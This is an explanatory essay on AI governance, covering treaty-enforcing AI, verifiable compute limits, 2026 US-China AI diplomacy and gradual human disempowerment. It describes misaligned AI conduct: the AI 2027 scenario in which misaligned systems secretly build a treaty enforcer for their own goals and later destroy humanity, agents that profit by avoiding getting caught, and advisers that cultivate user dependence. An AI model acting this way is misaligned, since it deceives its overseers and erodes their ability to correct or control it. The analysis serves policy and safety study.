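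**A treaty-enforcing AI built jointly by rivals** appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war, and their AI systems propose a treaty. Both countries replace those systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty. They also replace their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering.

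Because neither side could alter such an enforcer, it might hold even a rising power to its agreements. It could also inspect secret data centres without revealing one country's secrets to the other.

In the scenario, however, the treaty is a trick. The two AI systems that design Consensus-1 are both misaligned and build it to serve their own goals, and it later wipes out humanity. The rivals couldn't check the two systems they had asked to build it, even though it was meant to check everyone else. People could reduce this danger by using older, better-understood AI for the work, or by having each country's engineers examine every step. Both precautions take time, and two governments on the edge of war may not have much.

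An off switch doesn't fully solve the problem either. If each country could switch the enforcer off alone, either could do so just before breaking the treaty. If both had to agree and the enforcer favoured one country, that country would refuse. One compromise is to let either country switch the enforcer off, but have this automatically shut down the most powerful data centres in both. Neither country would then gain much by switching it off, unless it had a secret data centre elsewhere.

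### Limits that rivals could verify

An enforcer with a narrow task needs less power and is easier to trust. States could agree, for example, to limit the computing power used to train any one model, or to allow the most capable systems only in registered data centres. They could also agree to stop development at a certain level of capability until researchers knew how to go further safely. Each state would need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement, and computing power is easier to check than most other parts of AI development.

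The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, and those factories depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Monitoring could therefore work in several steps:

1. Chip makers report every advanced chip they sell, and each buyer reports where its chips are.
2. Inspectors visit data centres and check a random sample of chips against this register.
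3. Secure devices record how the chips are used, without copying the models or the data.
4. Inspectors repeat small parts of a training run to check that the records are true.
5. If the figures don't match, the other states can demand an explanation and further inspections.

Random sampling works well against large violations. If a country has secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, an inspector who looks for 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 0.1%, the inspector has to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. The inspector must also be able to tell a real chip from a fake one with a copied serial number.

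Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. A data centre may use the same chips to process a hospital's patient records in the morning and train a dangerous model at night, and its owner won't want foreign inspectors to read either. The automatic monitors that Peterson and colleagues describe would suit this task, because they could report only whether a training run had passed the limit. But both countries would have to trust the monitors, and their engineers haven't yet tested such devices against a determined state.

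A fixed limit on computing power also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, that capability would need only one-sixteenth as much computation after three years. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities. Small specialised models, such as some used in biology, could stay below almost any limit.

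Monitoring can be useful even if it's imperfect. If a secret project would take two years and inspectors had a 10% chance of finding it each month, they would have a 92% chance of finding it before it was finished, while other states still had time to respond. The same inspections would have only a 10% chance of catching a project that took one month, which is a reason to set the limit well below the level anybody considers dangerous.

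Verified limits also reduce the pressure to strike first, since a state has less to fear when it can see that its rival isn't seeking dominance. But limits don't determine who should hold the systems they allow, and a government could comply fully while using those systems to oppress its own people.

### The diplomacy of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest proposal to commit to, because a company can let in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, while slowing down alone would let rivals move ahead. Meta's chief executive,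 Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, using internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could discover a problem that a company's staff had missed or hidden, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop the company from going ahead.

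A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI. Ben Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House expected the two countries to meet by November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments described the agreement almost identically, except that the U.S. used "super intelligence" where China used "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability.

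The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

These details will largely decide whether the channel is useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Australia has already reported such a case, saying an OpenAI agent had breached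 a government health data portal.

Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital. A quick, believable warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American government. But Washington could send the same message if it had ordered the attack, so Beijing would want evidence, perhaps including records the company considered secret. Triolo expected the survival of the channel for such warnings to depend on how well both sides protected this kind of information.

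In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, and that the two countries were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. Shared testing methods could be a first step towards limits, because two countries can't agree to stop at a dangerous capability until they agree on how to measure it.

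Neither the United States nor China has announced a limit on AI development or a way to inspect the other's chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives both a reason to keep going. Bostrom points out that the United States and the Soviet Union lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and managed only limited disarmament, although both accepted that the danger was real.

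## How people could lose influence without any attack

Even if defenders stopped every attack and every government kept its agreements, people could end up with little say over their future, which would make the fifth premise of the optimistic argument false. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which people keep voting and holding office while actual power moves to automated processes that operate without regard to them. This equilibrium could last a long time, and reaching it requires neither malice nor a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

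People might live well and still be disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back, however numerous and rich they are. The second condition matters because a country that lets an AI system run its tax office has lost very little if it could take the work back next year.

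### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way this could happen, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story runs as follows:

1. Software companies sell AI management assistants that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do almost all of their work.
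2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do, some right up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Together, those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon operate without any outside supplier.
4. These firms replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. They also stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits.
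5. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the firms do harm. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content.
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply most of what people need. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

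Any one firm could stop after the first step, but a rival would take its customers and carry on. Critch changes the details to show how little they matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Making one firm or one AI system safer would therefore not be enough, and Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

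The story depends on firms quickly adopting whatever is most efficient. One reader of the post objected that large organisations can stay inefficient for years and that customers may rebel. Some hospitals and power companies still run decades-old equipment, which supports this objection. But inefficiency protects people only while the inefficient firms survive.

### Why institutions have served people

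The firms Critch describes stop serving people once they no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the economy, states and culture, and argues that all three have served people fairly well partly because none could work without them.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms therefore have to please people as customers and attract them as employees. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

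States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its citizens badly enough risks a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still taxes its workers and recruits its soldiers from among them, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their military service.

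Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, such a belief could keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and later models were trained on them. With a few lines of prompting, even another company's model would adopt the same personality.

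These systems can restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies and voters control governments, but companies can also influence governments and voters. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken people's influence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer relies on their money.

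Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote organise, and their opposition can slow a technology or change its course. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict. This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline in people's influence less likely, although a violent one might be no better. Strikes have worked because employers needed the strikers, so opposition would be much stronger before automation than after it.

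### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also change the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish, meaning they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines a company that tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

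Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Inheritance:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differences in success:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for selection. Agents vary because users give them different tools and instructions, even if most run on a few underlying models. Developers build new models with the code, data and methods of older ones, and popular products get more copies. But web browsers meet these conditions too, as Hendrycks points out, and competition among them mostly produced faster and safer browsers. Meeting the conditions means that selection will happen, but it doesn't determine which traits selection will favour.

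The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have usually chosen obedient ones. Suppose a dishonest agent earns 10% more than an honest one, and each gets copies in proportion to its earnings. If companies detect and scrap more than about 9% of the dishonest agents in each generation, the honest ones spread faster. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that have "gone feral" and reproduce without human control.

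So the answer depends largely on who decides which systems to copy. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds that a group of scientists who have warned about "evolvable AI" make much the same distinction between breeding, where people choose what gets copied, and evolution outside human control. They add that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without having any intelligence.

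But control over breeding doesn't guarantee a good result. A company that breeds for profit will scrap an agent that cheats the company, but perhaps not one that cheats its customers. Breeders also can't select against faults they don't see, and Hendrycks notes that an agent can spread just by seeming useful.

### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

Soon after Critch published the story, Paul Christiano objected that if every firm in it had an AI system that did what its owners wanted, it is hard to see how the owners would end up without food or air. An aligned AI chief executive would also automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of the profits, but it would do so for the shareholders and pay them when they asked. It would warn the board if the firm was heading for disaster, while there was still time to act. In Christiano's view, a system that keeps its board happy from day to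 day while drifting away from what the board really wants is plainly misaligned.

Christiano also thought that caring for people would cost too little to decide the competition. To adapt an example of his, suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and a more generous group reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous group's share of it has fallen by only about 30%. Another participant added that the United States, China and their allies already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers warned these countries' leaders, the leaders would have the motive and the power to act.

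Critch replied that the board itself might stop talking with its AI chief executive. In his scenario, the AI at first meets the board regularly to check what it wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but it obeys. Every board would prefer that all firms keep the meetings, but a firm that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors.

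He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, only 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but dropping the meetings makes correction less likely.

Suppose there are ten such firms. Each firm that drops the meetings gains 2 units, but the resulting loss of human control leaves the owners of all ten firms 1 unit worse off. Whatever the others do, a firm is 1 unit better off if it drops them. If all ten do so, each ends up 8 units worse off than if they had all kept them. Even if an honest adviser explains this perfectly, the payoffs stay the same unless a binding agreement or a law changes them.

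Critch's story therefore requires either misaligned AI or a coordination problem that good advice can't solve. Advisers could help with coordination by negotiating and monitoring an agreement far more cheaply than lawyers do, although competition law might forbid the firms to make one. Within a country, the government could require the meetings. The problem is hardest between countries, where nobody can impose a law and each side has to verify what the other is doing. In 2021 Critch estimated a chance of at least 10% that rival societies would race each other to extinction in this way this century, and a chance of at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much weight he put on coordination.

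The reply also assumes that the aligned AI works for ordinary people. Companies and governments will run many of the most powerful systems, and an AI that faithfully serves a ministry will also help it seek a larger budget. Kulveit and colleagues accept that every AI system might do exactly what its operator asks while society drifts away from what people want. A citizen with no job and no property might still be in a weak position, even with an excellent AI adviser.

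Advice can shift power to the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can either answer a question well now or cultivate the user's dependence on it, much as a company may set low prices at first to win customers who will later find it hard to switch. An aligned adviser wouldn't aim to create dependence, but a user who already relies on an adviser for everything may be unable to tell whether it is aligned.

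Tom Davidson is more hopeful in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, so handing some decisions to aligned AI could give people more control over what happens to them, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He also thinks people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops and they come to understand it better. This is a good reason to worry less about losses that people can see and reverse. It is less reassuring if officials lose the skill to judge decisions they no longer make, as *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts.

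### What the figures on work and delegation show

People can hand over work very quickly, as Anthropic's programmers did when they let Claude write most of their code. But Claude's share of the code doesn't show who decided what to build. Programmers who check an AI's code and reject it if it is wrong still have authority over the work, even though they no longer write the code themselves.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's values or lead the user to act against those values. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. However, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, so a developer that chose its models by user ratings could end up choosing models that pose more of it.

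A count of conversations can't show what happens to companies or governments, but *Who's in Charge?* suggests how conversations and institutions might be connected. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they work faster, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still approves all of it.

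Employment figures are an even less direct guide. A fall in hiring in 2025 or 2026 could come from high interest rates as well as from AI, and earlier technologies often moved workers into new jobs. Good figures wouldn't rule out a problem either. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path on which wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. A steady fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be a clearer warning. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised, but companies have little reason to publish either figure.

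### Vetoes, ownership and limits on automated decisions

The most direct remedy is to let a person veto what an AI system decides. Suppose a company's AI makes 5,000 decisions a day, and a person needs five minutes to review one. The company would need about 52 full-time reviewers, and a rival without them would have lower costs and act faster. If only the 100 most important decisions needed approval, one reviewer could nearly manage. Vetoes are therefore most practical for rare decisions that are hard to undo, such as giving an AI system command of weapons. They also fail if reviewers grow tired of checking and approve by habit, or if they know only what the AI tells them.

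Broad ownership would make up for lost wages. Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still go to people. But owners can lose their position when an economy changes quickly, as England's landowners did to industrialists. Most people also own few shares, so a government would have to distribute them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. An income that a government can cut gives people less power than one they earn, unless they can still remove that government.

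Governments can also restrict what machines decide. Since 2018, EU law has generally barred organisations from using automation alone to make decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this could cover a credit agency's automatic score if lenders relied heavily on it. The ruling matters because the court considered how the decision is made in practice. A rule requiring only a human signature would be easy to satisfy and would give people almost no protection.

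Every such rule gives up some of the benefit of AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more benefit a rule gives up, the more companies will try to get round it. If only some countries adopt such a rule, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. As with the alignment tax, the rules that slow growth would be the hardest to keep. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time, and admit that nobody has a convincing plan for what should follow.

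Some precautions require so little that a country could adopt them without waiting for others. A government could have its staff run the tax office without AI for a week each year, as a power company might practise running a station by hand. If the staff could no longer do the work, the government would find out while it could still train people to do it.
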